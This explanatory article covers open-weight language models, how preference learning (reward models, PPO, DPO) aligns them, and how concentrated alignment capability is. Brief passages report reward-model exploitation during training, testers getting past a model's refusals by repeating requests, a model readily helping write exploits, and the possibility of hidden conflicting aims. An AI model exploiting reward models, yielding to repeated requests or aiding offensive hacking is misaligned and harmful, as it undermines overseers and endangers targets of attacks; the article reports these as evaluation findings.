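# Open-weight language models and who can train aligned models

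## Open weights, preference learning and three meanings of "aligned"

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Companies and public bodies in China, the United States and Europe release such models, and on common tests the best of them trail the leading closed systems by months. In policy debates, supporters of openness argue that free models, tools and data allow more than a handful of firms to build well-behaved AI. Critics answer that anyone who can download a model can also retrain it for harm without the original developer's knowledge. Both arguments depend on how a raw text predictor becomes an assistant that follows most instructions and declines some, and on which parts of that process stay with the model after its release.

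### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes text and returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The weights, or parameters, are the numbers inside the function. Training sets them through many small adjustments, and the trained weights contain what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights file and enough hardware can run the model or continue training it from where the developer stopped.

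The developer of a closed model keeps that file on its own servers, and customers use the model through a website or a programming interface. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is a current example. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, the model took first place in November 2026 on a benchmark index that both Anthropic and Google cite.

Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, 2026, is an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion parameters. It uses 55 billion of them to compute each token. According to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*, the licence lets users run, fine-tune, modify and redistribute the model, including commercially, if they follow Amazon's acceptable use policy. The policy binds users legally but doesn't change the model file. Other open-weight licences differ in how much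 they restrict use. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, marks some open-weight models as unrestricted (Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6) and others as open for restricted use only (Google's Gemma 4 31B).

A fully open model comes with its training data, code and training recipe as well as its weights. Amazon (2026) calls Ergo "a fully open-weights model", which describes the weights but doesn't promise access to the data. Full openness is rare among well-known releases. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open models and found none that included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source. The same report describes an exception, a national model that a Swiss public consortium trained on public supercomputers and released with its weights, data and training code. The testing firm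 Artificial Analysis also gives high openness scores to K2-V2, from the Institute of Foundation Models, and to OLMo 2 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI. Outsiders can modify a model with only its weights, but the data and recipe help them investigate why it behaves as it does, because they can repeat a training step with one ingredient changed and see what happens.

### From text predictor to assistant

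Every assistant starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict text. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes this stage as the one that takes the most computing power. The model processes trillions of tokens, and each adjustment raises the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Every token counts the same, whether from a careful textbook or an angry forum thread. The base model therefore contains a great deal of information but cannot distinguish answers people would like from answers they would not. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its data. All later training is called post-training.

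Instruction tuning comes first. Developers collect prompts paired with good answers and continue the same next-token training on those pairs, so that the model learns to answer. The training data contains only good examples, with no comparisons to show which of two plausible answers people would prefer, and the resulting model can still be unhelpful, dishonest or unsafe.

Preference data records which of a model's answers people prefer. In the pipeline that OpenAI made standard, the instruction-tuned model writes several answers to each prompt, typically four to nine, and human labellers rank them from best to worst. Developers then split each ranking into pairs, so four answers give six pairs and nine give thirty-six. These judgements are noisy. Wang and colleagues summarise a 2022 Anthropic study in which the researchers chose crowdworkers for the quality of their writing and accepted agreement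 of only about 63% between the workers and themselves, because they wanted varied data.

From these pairs developers train a reward model, a second language model that returns a single score instead of text. The link between scores and judgements is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

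Here r_a and r_b are the scores of two answers to the same prompt. If the scores are equal, the predicted chance that a person prefers a is one half. If a scores one point higher, the chance is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73, and a gap of two points gives about 0.88. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both scores does not change it. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the recorded choice. If a scores one point higher, the penalty is about 0.31 if the labeller preferred a and about 1.31 if the labeller preferred b. Over the whole dataset, this moves the scores towards the order in which people ranked the answers. Standard training gives every pair the same weight, whether the labeller's preference was slight or strong.

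In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers do not simply maximise the score. They maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y an answer, π the model in training and π_ref a frozen copy of the instruction-tuned model from which it started. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model has moved: it is the average, over the new model's own answers, of ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. The number β sets the price of moving. Suppose β is 0.1 and the new model has become twenty times as likely as the old one to give a certain answer. The objective then subtracts 0.1 × ln 20, about 0.3 points, from that answer's reward. For an answer that the old model would practically never have given, the subtraction grows without limit.

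The penalty is needed because the reward model only estimates what people want, and a language model optimised hard against it learns to exploit its errors. Anthropic tested this by splitting its preference data in half and training a separate reward model on each half. The researchers then trained language models against one reward model and scored them with both. The two scores agreed early in training, but at high rewards the first showed gains that the second did not. Larger reward models were more robust to this problem.

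This training takes a lot of memory and computation. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs four models in memory at once: the model in training, the frozen copy, the reward model, and a value model that estimates how well an unfinished answer will score. It also has to generate fresh answers throughout training. Developers can reduce these demands somewhat. OpenAI used a single reward model of 6 billion parameters for language models of every size, after finding that larger reward models, up to 175 billion parameters, were unstable and needed much more computation.

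For mathematics and programming, the reward can instead come from a computer checking whether a final answer is right or whether code passes its tests. Much recent progress in reasoning comes from such checks. They don't measure whether an answer is tactful, honest or safe to give, so preference learning remains the part of post-training most relevant to alignment.

### Direct preference optimization

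In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimization (DPO), which removes the need for a separate reward model. DPO starts from the mathematical fact that, for any given reward, one can write down the model that maximises the objective above.

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The best model takes the starting model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

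r(x, y) = β × ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β × ln Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x), since it runs over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is a prediction about human preferences that contains nothing except the two language models:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(β × ln[π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)] − β × ln[π(b|x) / π_ref(b|x)])

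Developers can now adjust the language model until this formula predicts the recorded choices. If β is again 0.1, and training has multiplied the probability of answer a by e^5 (about 148) and divided that of b by the same factor, the difference inside the brackets is 0.1 × (5 + 5) = 1, and the predicted preference is again 0.73. Over two hundred tokens, a factor of e^5 is a change of only about 2.5% per token, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one, and has the largest effect on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

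The method needs much less computing power, which matters to anyone without a large cluster. It removes the need for PPO's reward model and value model, and for generating answers during training. A research group can use it with a downloaded model, a frozen copy of that model and a file of preference pairs. Wang and colleagues describe the whole procedure as reduced to "a simple classification loss". Others have published files of preference pairs, so outsiders need not hire labellers.

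The method's training data does not adapt as the new model's behaviour changes. The pairs are fixed in advance, and another model often wrote the answers in them. In a 2022 study, Anthropic instead retrained its reward models and language models roughly every week on fresh feedback from models already in use, and crowdworkers rated the results substantially higher. A group without a steady supply of users or paid raters cannot easily copy that, however cheap the training step becomes.

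### Three meanings of "aligned"

People use "aligned" for at least three different properties, and a good deal of confusion about open models comes from sliding between them.

In one sense, a model is aligned if it follows the preferences it was trained on. The formulas above measure this property, which is relative to a dataset. If labellers had consistently preferred rude answers, a rude model would be aligned in this sense. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that labellers rank the outputs, but project managers or clients often choose which values the ranking should favour.

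A second meaning is that the model refuses harmful requests. Testers can check this fairly directly by sending such requests and counting refusals. Newspapers and regulators often mean this when they call a model safe.

The third meaning is that the model has no aims that conflict with those of the people it serves. This is much harder to test, because it concerns why the model behaves as it does. Researchers disagree about how far current models have aims at all. Training objectives depend only on prompts and answers, so a model with conflicting aims would earn the same reward as one without them if it gave the same preferred answers. This means that neither a high preference score nor a consistent record of refusing harmful requests can show that a model is aligned in this sense.

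Anthropic's 2022 data shows how a model can meet the first standard and fail the second. The researchers collected preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness in separate datasets. For the harmlessness data, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful of two answers. A reward model trained on helpfulness alone did worse than chance at picking the harmless answer, presumably because a full answer to a dangerous question looks more helpful than a refusal. An assistant trained with that reward model will follow its preference data faithfully and help with requests it ought to refuse, even though the training worked correctly.

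A reward model trained only on harmlessness also failed, doing worse than chance on helpfulness. An assistant that refused every request would never comply with a harmful one, but it would be useless. Training on both datasets largely solved the problem, because a single reward model could learn both. So a developer can get the first two properties together, but must deliberately include both in the training data.

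### Safety training and system-level safeguards

Refusals come from safety training, the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline or limit harmful help. This training changes the model's weights, so its effects are present in every copy. Other protections are outside the model. A company that runs a closed model can filter inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious usage patterns and ban accounts. It can also decide who gets access, as OpenAI did when it limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers.

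The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that these system-level safeguards do not survive a release because they require control over access to the model. A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers can still add filters to its own service, but it cannot add them to copies on other people's machines or recall those copies when a new weakness is found. That leaves safety training, which people who hold the weights can often undo easily.

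Some open-weight models have few safeguards to remove. When AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro on hacking exercises, the model occasionally refused, mostly on reverse-engineering tasks, and the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 together. According to The Decoder, the model helped with writing exploits and with offensive operations without objecting. Kimi K3 may follow its preference data very well, which would make it aligned in the first sense. On these requests it is not aligned in the second sense, and the tests don't show whether it is aligned in the third.

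### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

In late 2026, most of the strongest open-weight models come from the Chinese companies Moonshot AI (the Kimi series), Z.ai (GLM) and DeepSeek. Among their Western competitors, France's Mistral released the weights of Large 4, as PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports, and Amazon followed with Ergo.

The gap between open and closed models is usually stated as the time since a closed model first reached the best open model's current score. Such figures measure capability, not alignment in any of the three meanings. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag since January at four months, using its combined index of benchmark results. The difference was 8 points on that index, roughly the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Seven months earlier Epoch had estimated a lag of about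 three months, so these two figures show no sign that open models are steadily catching up.

Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives the most recent numbers, from December 3, 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4, and it grows by a day each day until a stronger open model appears. Over the past two and a half years, several flagship open models were two to six months behind when they were released.

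The gap is wider in hacking ability, which matters most to the argument from misuse. AISI reported in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them, compared with a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. This suggested that the gap was narrowing, but AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI used its own cyber index to estimate that the newer GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind closed models. AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so the October figure does not prove that the gap has widened again, but it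 does make it hard to claim that the gap is still shrinking.

Public benchmarks may also overstate how well open models compare with closed ones. Amazon published Ergo's results on DeepSWE, a common programming benchmark, and on a private set of software tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of training. On DeepSWE, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Ergo 74.2, ahead of the closed Opus 5.5 (71.3) and GPT-6 Astra (71.2). On the private tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 85.3 and GPT-6 Astra 80.8, while Ergo scored 65.4 and Kimi 58.6. These are Amazon's own tests, but it had every motive to make Ergo look good, so the unfavourable comparison with closed models is more believable. Raschka notes that closed developers may also have had models at a given level for some time before selling access to them. The gap of three or four months therefore better describes how products compare on public tests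 than what their developers can do.

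## What it takes to align a model, and what it means for that ability to be concentrated

Alignment capability is the practical ability to give a capable model the intended behaviour and to check that the model has it. Checking matters as much as training. A group that can run DPO on preference pairs but can't test how the resulting model behaves when people try to misuse it has only part of the ability. "Behaviour" here covers the first two meanings of "aligned", following trained preferences and refusing harmful requests. There is no accepted test for the third, the absence of conflicting aims, so even the largest laboratories lack the full ability in that sense.

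Aligning a model requires base weights, training software, compute, preference data, feedback from real use, evaluations and skilled staff. Reliable prices for these are scarce. A few of the available prices come from company accounts, but most come from leaks, vendors or investors.

### Weights, software and compute

Training a strong base model costs more than most outsiders can pay. OpenAI spent around $100 million to train GPT-4, according to *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, part of a 2024 report on open weights by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). Outsiders can avoid that expense by downloading an open-weight model, but even the best of these trail the leading closed models by some months.

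Training software is free. Libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow do the underlying mathematics, and Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues argue in *Beyond Release* (2025) that such tools, together with free courses, can narrow the gap between rich and poor developers. But the software doesn't come with the right settings for reinforcement learning, which is sensitive to choices such as the size of each adjustment and the value of β. A bad choice can waste an expensive run. According to *Prime Intellect launches RL environment hub* (2025), TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with Will Brown of Prime Intellect, only frontier laboratories had both the hardware budgets and the tested settings, and a meaningful reinforcement learning run cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Prime Intellect, a start-up that runs an open collection of training tasks, wants to lower this barrier, so it has some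 interest in describing it as high.

A start-up or a well-funded institute could afford a single run at that price. The large companies spend far more. Anthropic disclosed in its IPO prospectus that it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

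Press reports collected by Epoch AI put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, the latter spread over several years. OpenAI spent more than $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026), which relays a Financial Times story with unnamed sources. The Decoder reports that OpenAI plans to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* gives an earlier forecast of $19 billion for the same year.

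None of these totals separates out post-training. Anthropic treats its compute as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides it between training, research and customers. Nobody outside the companies therefore knows how much compute it takes to align Claude or GPT-6, and the totals give only a loose upper bound. An outsider wouldn't need to match the whole post-training budget, because much of it presumably goes toward improving mathematics and programming.

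Public funding does little to offset this concentration. In January 2023, planners of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a shared computing service for American researchers, requested $2.6 billion over six years. Anthropic's compute bill for half a year is more than three times that six-year total.

### Data, feedback, tests and people

The early preference datasets were small enough for a university to imitate. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what developers have published about their alignment work, notes that OpenAI hired 40 contractors for the 2022 project behind its standard pipeline. Anthropic released about 160,000 comparisons from its work that year. By 2023, Meta had collected about 1.4 million for Llama 2.

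Current spending is far higher, though nobody outside the laboratories knows the exact amount. Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, estimates that each leading laboratory spends roughly $1 billion a year on annotation services. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, gives figures from the leaked accounts of one supplier, Mercor. Its revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, of which about 91%, or $559 million, came from companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models under most AI products. Mercor has several such customers and several competitors, so its accounts are compatible with Hovde's estimate but can't confirm it.

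About two thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors, who include lawyers, doctors and researchers with doctorates. They judge legal reasoning, medical analysis and complicated code, where an ordinary crowdworker often couldn't tell which of two answers was better. Outsiders can hire such people too, but the price per judgement must be much higher than it was in 2022.

Some of the money now goes to reinforcement learning environments, simulated workplaces in which software checks whether the model has completed a task. Estimates of Anthropic's spending on them differ widely. Barber and Denain, in a newsletter published by Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* puts Anthropic's spending with vendors of coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions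 a year. The first figure is a budget under discussion, the second is an investor's guess about one part of the market, and Anthropic has disclosed neither. Because environments mostly teach a model to finish tasks, adding all of this spending to the cost of human data would overstate the cost of alignment.

There are free alternatives to buying preference data. Anthropic's 2022 comparisons and sets from Stanford and Nvidia are public, and Meta trained its first Llama 2 reward models partly on public data while it collected its own. Chalkidis cautions that nobody can say how closely the public sets resemble the private ones. Developers also increasingly use models to write and judge the training data. This cuts the cost for everyone, but an outsider then needs a good model to do the judging.

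Feedback from real use is harder to replace. OpenAI drew about 41,000 of the prompts for its 2022 preference data from customers and about 10,000 from labellers. NTIA quotes academics who observe that developers of open models generally lack the interaction logs that closed developers use to improve theirs. People run open models on their own machines and customise them heavily, so the experience they gain is scattered. An outsider can get such logs by running a popular service, but that requires building a business as well as a model.

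Evaluations are partly public. Anyone can run the common benchmarks for the price of the compute, and open-weight models have encouraged people to write more of them. AISI and CAISI publish results on some open-weight models, which saves outsiders work, but the two institutes choose the questions. Private tests can give different results, as Amazon's did for Ergo. A group that intends to release an assistant needs its own private tests and people who are good at provoking bad behaviour.

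Companies compete fiercely for such people. OpenAI is setting aside about $20 billion in extra stock compensation through 2030 to keep and attract researchers and engineers, and Meta has reportedly made nine-figure offers. Data suppliers now compete for staff too. Forbes' *The AI Talent Wars Have Hit Data Labeling* (2026) describes Mercor recruiters offering a rival's staff signing bonuses of $500,000 to $2 million. Universities still train researchers, and DPO came from Stanford, so outsiders have access to talent, but they will struggle to keep people who have already run post-training on a very large model.

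### Why a download is not enough

Solaiman and colleagues distinguish the release of a component, which makes it available, from access, which determines who can use it. They divide access into resourcing (the hardware and money to run the component), technical usability (the tools, skill and permission to work with it) and utility (whether it does what a particular user needs). They wrote this framework for generative AI in general, but it fits alignment well.

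The number of chips a model needs depends largely on memory. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's open-weight model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone need eleven chips. A conversation of the maximum length takes another 123 gigabytes, which raises the total to twelve chips. At the early 2025 price of about $25,000 a chip, twelve cost about $300,000, not including servers and electricity. Storing each parameter in one byte lowers the minimum to eight chips, which cost about $200,000.

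Training the model takes more memory, because the computer must also store information about how to adjust each parameter. Full fine-tuning needs 3.25 terabytes, which fills 41 chips costing about $1 million. Amazon's Ergo has 2.7 times as many parameters, so at the same ratio it would need about 110 chips, costing about $2.8 million. PPO could require still more because it needs additional models.

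A group can reduce its costs by renting chips by the hour or by using low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged, sometimes with a loss of performance. It can also choose a smaller model. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1, made by distillation (training one model on another's outputs), runs on a personal computer. Outsiders can therefore still do alignment work, though high costs push them towards smaller models and less extensive changes.

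Technical usability can even favour closed models. Solaiman and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek v3 with two closed models, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that customers could fine-tune all four. The developers of the closed models supplied the hardware and the interface. Claude also cost $3 per million input tokens, compared with $5 for a hosted copy of Llama. But the provider of a closed model can monitor what customers do, change the model without notice or block their accounts. Someone who downloads Llama avoids these risks, but must know how to configure a cluster and read a custom licence.

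How useful open weights are depends on what the user wants to do with them. Llama 3.1 officially supports eight languages, and Swahili isn't one of them. A Kenyan group that wants an assistant that is polite in Swahili would gain little from Llama's free weights and more from DeepSeek v3, which lists Swahili.

### What developers disclose about their methods

If outsiders can't tell from the weights how a company aligned its model, they have to rely on what the company writes about it. Chalkidis searched the public documents of six model families for answers to ten questions: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The questions included who chose the objectives, how the company hired and prepared its labellers, how much preference data it collected and whether it published any. He graded each answer from 0 (no information) to 4 (complete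 by the standards of open science).

Only GPT, Claude and Llama scored high, and only for early versions. OpenAI's 2022 paper gave the labellers' ages, education and location and linked to their instructions. OpenAI described the process briefly for GPT-4, and its later documents add almost nothing. The survey's most recent documents for GPT and Claude, from 2025, do not explain whether or how the companies still use human preference data. Of the five companies, only Anthropic has published preference data from a surveyed model family, and it did so in 2022.

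Open weights made little difference to how much companies disclosed. Google disclosed less about the open-weight Gemma than about the closed Gemini, although it says that Gemma follows Gemini's methods. For both Gemma and Qwen, Chalkidis found no information about who chose the objectives, how each company hired its labellers or how it ranked the objectives when they conflicted.

OpenAI told its labellers to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Meta told the people who wrote example answers for Llama 2 to put harmlessness first when a prompt could lead to a problematic response. Two groups with the same software and base model could end up with noticeably different assistants if they followed different instructions like these, and neither could work out the other's instructions from the weights.

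Chalkidis doubts that secrecy is the main reason for the decline, though he doesn't rule it out. He thinks companies have turned their attention to reasoning and to models that use tools, have little new to report about human feedback, and rely more on data that models generate. The explanation matters to outsiders because newcomers can still learn most of what they need from the papers of 2022 and 2023 if the methods have hardly changed, but those papers describe an obsolete process if companies have improved the methods in private. Public documents can't settle this, since a company would publish the same thing whether it had nothing new to report or was keeping its methods secret.

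The survey is a working paper by a single author, so the grades are one person's judgement. It also leaves out DeepSeek, Kimi and OLMo, so its results don't apply to fully open projects, which publish much more.

### Aligning small models and frontier models

Most people who have aligned a model outside a large company have aligned a small one. Whether this suggests they could align a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, depends on which ingredient of alignment is being considered.

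Alignment methods carry over fairly well from small models to large ones. The DPO formula is the same at every size, and a small reward model can help train a much larger language model. A group that has trained a well-behaved small model has shown that its software works and that its staff understand the process. If it fails at that size, it is unlikely to do better with a model a hundred times larger.

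Data and evaluations carry over much less well. Any competent programmer can compare two ten-line functions, but when a frontier model has spent hours rewriting a large program, comparing two attempts fairly might take an expert a full day. Testing small models also misses some failures. A small model that can't write a working exploit does little harm by agreeing to try, so testing it doesn't show whether the same training would restrain a model that can, such as Kimi K3. Outsiders can change a closed frontier model only through the developer's service and on the developer's terms.

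Aligning a small model well is good evidence of a group's skill, but only weak evidence that it could align a frontier model. A better test is whether an outside group can turn one of the largest open-weight models into an assistant that matches the original developer's version on helpfulness and refusals. The Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3, at 405 billion parameters, comes much closer to that test than any model small enough to run on a laptop.

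### Concentration

An ability is concentrated if few actors hold it and others cannot readily replace them. If only three companies aligned models for Icelandic speakers, but any competent group could do the same within a month, concentration would be low. The definition must also specify a date and a level of model capability, because many groups might be able to align a model as strong as the best of 2024 while only a handful could align the best of 2026.

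People who worry about concentration may mean that few actors can align a model. They may also mean that many can but rely on someone who could withdraw what they need, or that a few people control what counts as good behaviour even when many companies do the training.

Many firms can be able to adapt models and control how they behave while still depending on a few suppliers. In a hypothetical market, two hundred firms fine-tune models with their own staff and preference data, but all of them start from weights that three suppliers release. Control over behaviour is dispersed, because each firm decides how its assistant should behave. The suppliers can't recall files already downloaded, but they can stop releasing new ones or attach a stricter licence to the next version. After a year without new weights, the firms would be working from a starting point a year older, while closed models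 would have improved. NTIA raised a similar concern in 2024, warning that open weights alone could create an impression of competition while a few companies still controlled most of the compute and skilled people.

Firms that fine-tune a closed model through its developer's service are more exposed, because the developer can cut them off at once. Even the strongest companies depend partly on others. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power, resell its model Claude and compete with it. Having several suppliers makes the loss of one less serious, and this applies to data too. Scale AI sold data to all the large laboratories until Meta mostly absorbed it, as the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis recounts. Laboratories that no longer wanted to buy from a rival's supplier could turn to Mercor, Surge AI or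 Handshake AI.

A few people can control what models are trained to do even when several companies can do the training. All six model families that Chalkidis surveyed follow some version of a 2021 proposal, by researchers connected with Anthropic, that assistants should be helpful, honest and harmless. Five companies with their own staff and data took their basic objectives from that small group. The group's influence is limited, though, because the three words are vague enough for each company to interpret differently. Conversely, even if only one company could align models, it could train its model to follow rules written by a citizens' assembly, which would spread control over the rules more widely.

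The table below rates each ingredient by how easily an outsider can replace what the large companies have. "Open" means anyone can obtain a version good enough for serious work on a strong open-weight model, without a rival's continuing permission. "Partly open" means outsiders can get only a smaller, weaker or incomplete version. "Closed" means the holders generally keep it to themselves.

| Ingredient | Mark | Reason |
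|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Partly open | Anyone can download strong models, but the best closed weights are unavailable and new releases depend on a few suppliers |
| Training software | Open | The main libraries and methods are free, although the best settings for very large runs often stay private |
| Compute | Partly open | Outsiders can rent enough to fine-tune, but few can pay for repeated experiments on the largest models |
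| Preference data | Partly open | Useful public sets exist, but recent expert judgements belong to the companies that paid for them |
| Feedback from real use | Closed | Logs stay with whoever runs the service, and an outsider needs many users to build up its own |
| Evaluations | Partly open | Public benchmarks are free to use, but private tests and expert testers are harder to obtain |
| Skilled staff | Partly open | Universities teach the methods, but few people have post-trained a frontier model and large companies outbid others for them |

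## What open preference-learning projects have built and how well their models do

In early 2023, outsiders lacked recorded human judgements more than anything else. ChatGPT had made preference learning famous, but few of the human comparisons used to train such assistants were public, and most open training sets held text that language models had generated from fixed lists of task types. Two projects that year tried to help outsiders, one by collecting data and the other by writing software.

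### OpenAssistant

In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) objected to a "monopolization of access to quality data" by a few laboratories, which they believed kept everyone else out of alignment research. In response, they built a website where volunteers wrote and judged conversations. LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, hosted the code and gave legal advice.

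The volunteers built conversation trees. One person wrote an opening prompt, others wrote competing replies as the assistant, and others continued each reply as a user might, so the conversation branched. Any path down from the opening prompt reads as one conversation. The site divided the work into single steps, such as writing a reply or rating a message, so even brief contributions were usable. Writing prompts was so popular that the site chose at random which ones to continue. Several volunteers ranked the replies to the same message, and the project combined their rankings with a variant of Tideman's method, a voting procedure that gives priority to the pairwise contests with the largest majorities.

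The guidelines told volunteers that the assistant should warn people about dangerous activities and decline only what was illegal or highly inappropriate, rather than refuse whole categories of request.

More than 13,500 volunteers, about nine in ten of them men, produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. The most useful part is the 10,968 complete conversation trees, which hold 92,365 messages, or 57% of the total. Of the 66,497 trees overall, 52,159 consist of a single prompt still waiting to be chosen by lottery.

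Kilcher and colleagues used the data to fine-tune three families of open-weight base models, and outside testers compared the resulting models with ChatGPT. The chat rating below is an Elo score, the kind used to rate chess players. The second column gives scores on OpenAI's public collection of tests, and the third gives the share of HumanEval's programming problems that each model solved.

| Model | Chat rating | OpenAI Evals | HumanEval |
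|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 1110 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Falcon 40B, top-ranked conversations only | 1192 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Falcon 40B, mixed with other datasets | 1053 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| LLaMA 30B, instruction tuning | 979 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| LLaMA 30B, with reinforcement learning | 1068 | 0.51 | 0.15 |

One Falcon model beat ChatGPT on the chat rating but solved only 9% of the programming problems, compared with ChatGPT's 72%. Anyone who saw only the chat ratings in 2023 would have concluded that volunteers had caught up with OpenAI. Training on good conversations can teach a model to answer in a way people like, but it presumably can't add programming skill that the base model lacks.

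The LLaMA model with reinforcement learning had a chat rating 89 points above the one without, which corresponds to winning about 63% of comparisons, but it did slightly worse on the other two tests. OpenAI had found larger and more consistent gains in 2022. Kilcher and colleagues suspected that their reward model caused the difference. It was trained on rankings of human-written answers but had to score a language model's answers, whereas OpenAI's labellers had ranked the language model's own answers. This is plausible because reward models are least reliable on text unlike their training data, but the project had not yet tested it. Its members recommended the models for academic research only.

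### trlX

In 2023, most open tools for reinforcement learning from human feedback worked on small or medium-sized models. *trlX* (Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues, 2023) presented a free library, built at the research group CarperAI, that could train models of 70 billion parameters or more by spreading each one over many machines.

The library also helped people with a single graphics card. If a developer trains only a model's upper layers, the lower layers stay identical to those in PPO's frozen copy, so the two models can share them. Havrilla and colleagues could freeze about half the layers in models of 125 million to 20 billion parameters without lowering the best reward. For the larger models, this saved nearly 50% of the memory. The library supported low-rank adaptation too, which trained only 0.03% of the weights in a model with 6.9 billion parameters and cut memory use to a third.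 Together, such savings let a medium-sized model fit on one consumer card. These tests used an easy task about the sentiment of a text, so developers may be able to freeze fewer layers for harder tasks.

CarperAI then used the library to replicate two well-known results. The first was OpenAI's work on summarising Reddit posts. CarperAI tuned models on 129,772 posts, trained a reward model on 92,534 comparisons and ran PPO. Human judges compared each PPO model with a model of the same size that had only the supervised tuning. At 6 and 20 billion parameters, they preferred the PPO model more than 70% of the time. The second was Anthropic's work on helpful dialogue, where PPO models won at least 60% of comparisons at every size from 160 million parameters up. Judges in this test had instructions to ignore harmfulness when a user had asked for something harmful, because a harmful answer is "helpful"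 to that user. The replication therefore covers the first meaning of "aligned", following trained preferences, but not refusals.

trlX also included a cheaper method that, like DPO, learns from a fixed file of answers. It matched PPO's 60% on dialogue and came slightly behind it on summaries. Combined with low-rank adaptation, it trained a 20-billion-parameter model in 28 minutes on 16 chips, compared with 156 minutes on 32 chips for full training, and reached almost the same reward. That is about 7.5 chip-hours instead of 83.

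The project then stalled. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists 337 contributed changes from 57 people, with none in the most recent year it counted. When the index last checked, the code had not been updated for over two years, though a few users were still reporting problems. The project page, CarperAI's *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, has no notice that the work has ended. Anyone can still copy and repair the code, but someone has to update it each time the models and the libraries it depends on change, and in practice people moved to other libraries.

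### Preference data from models and from paid staff

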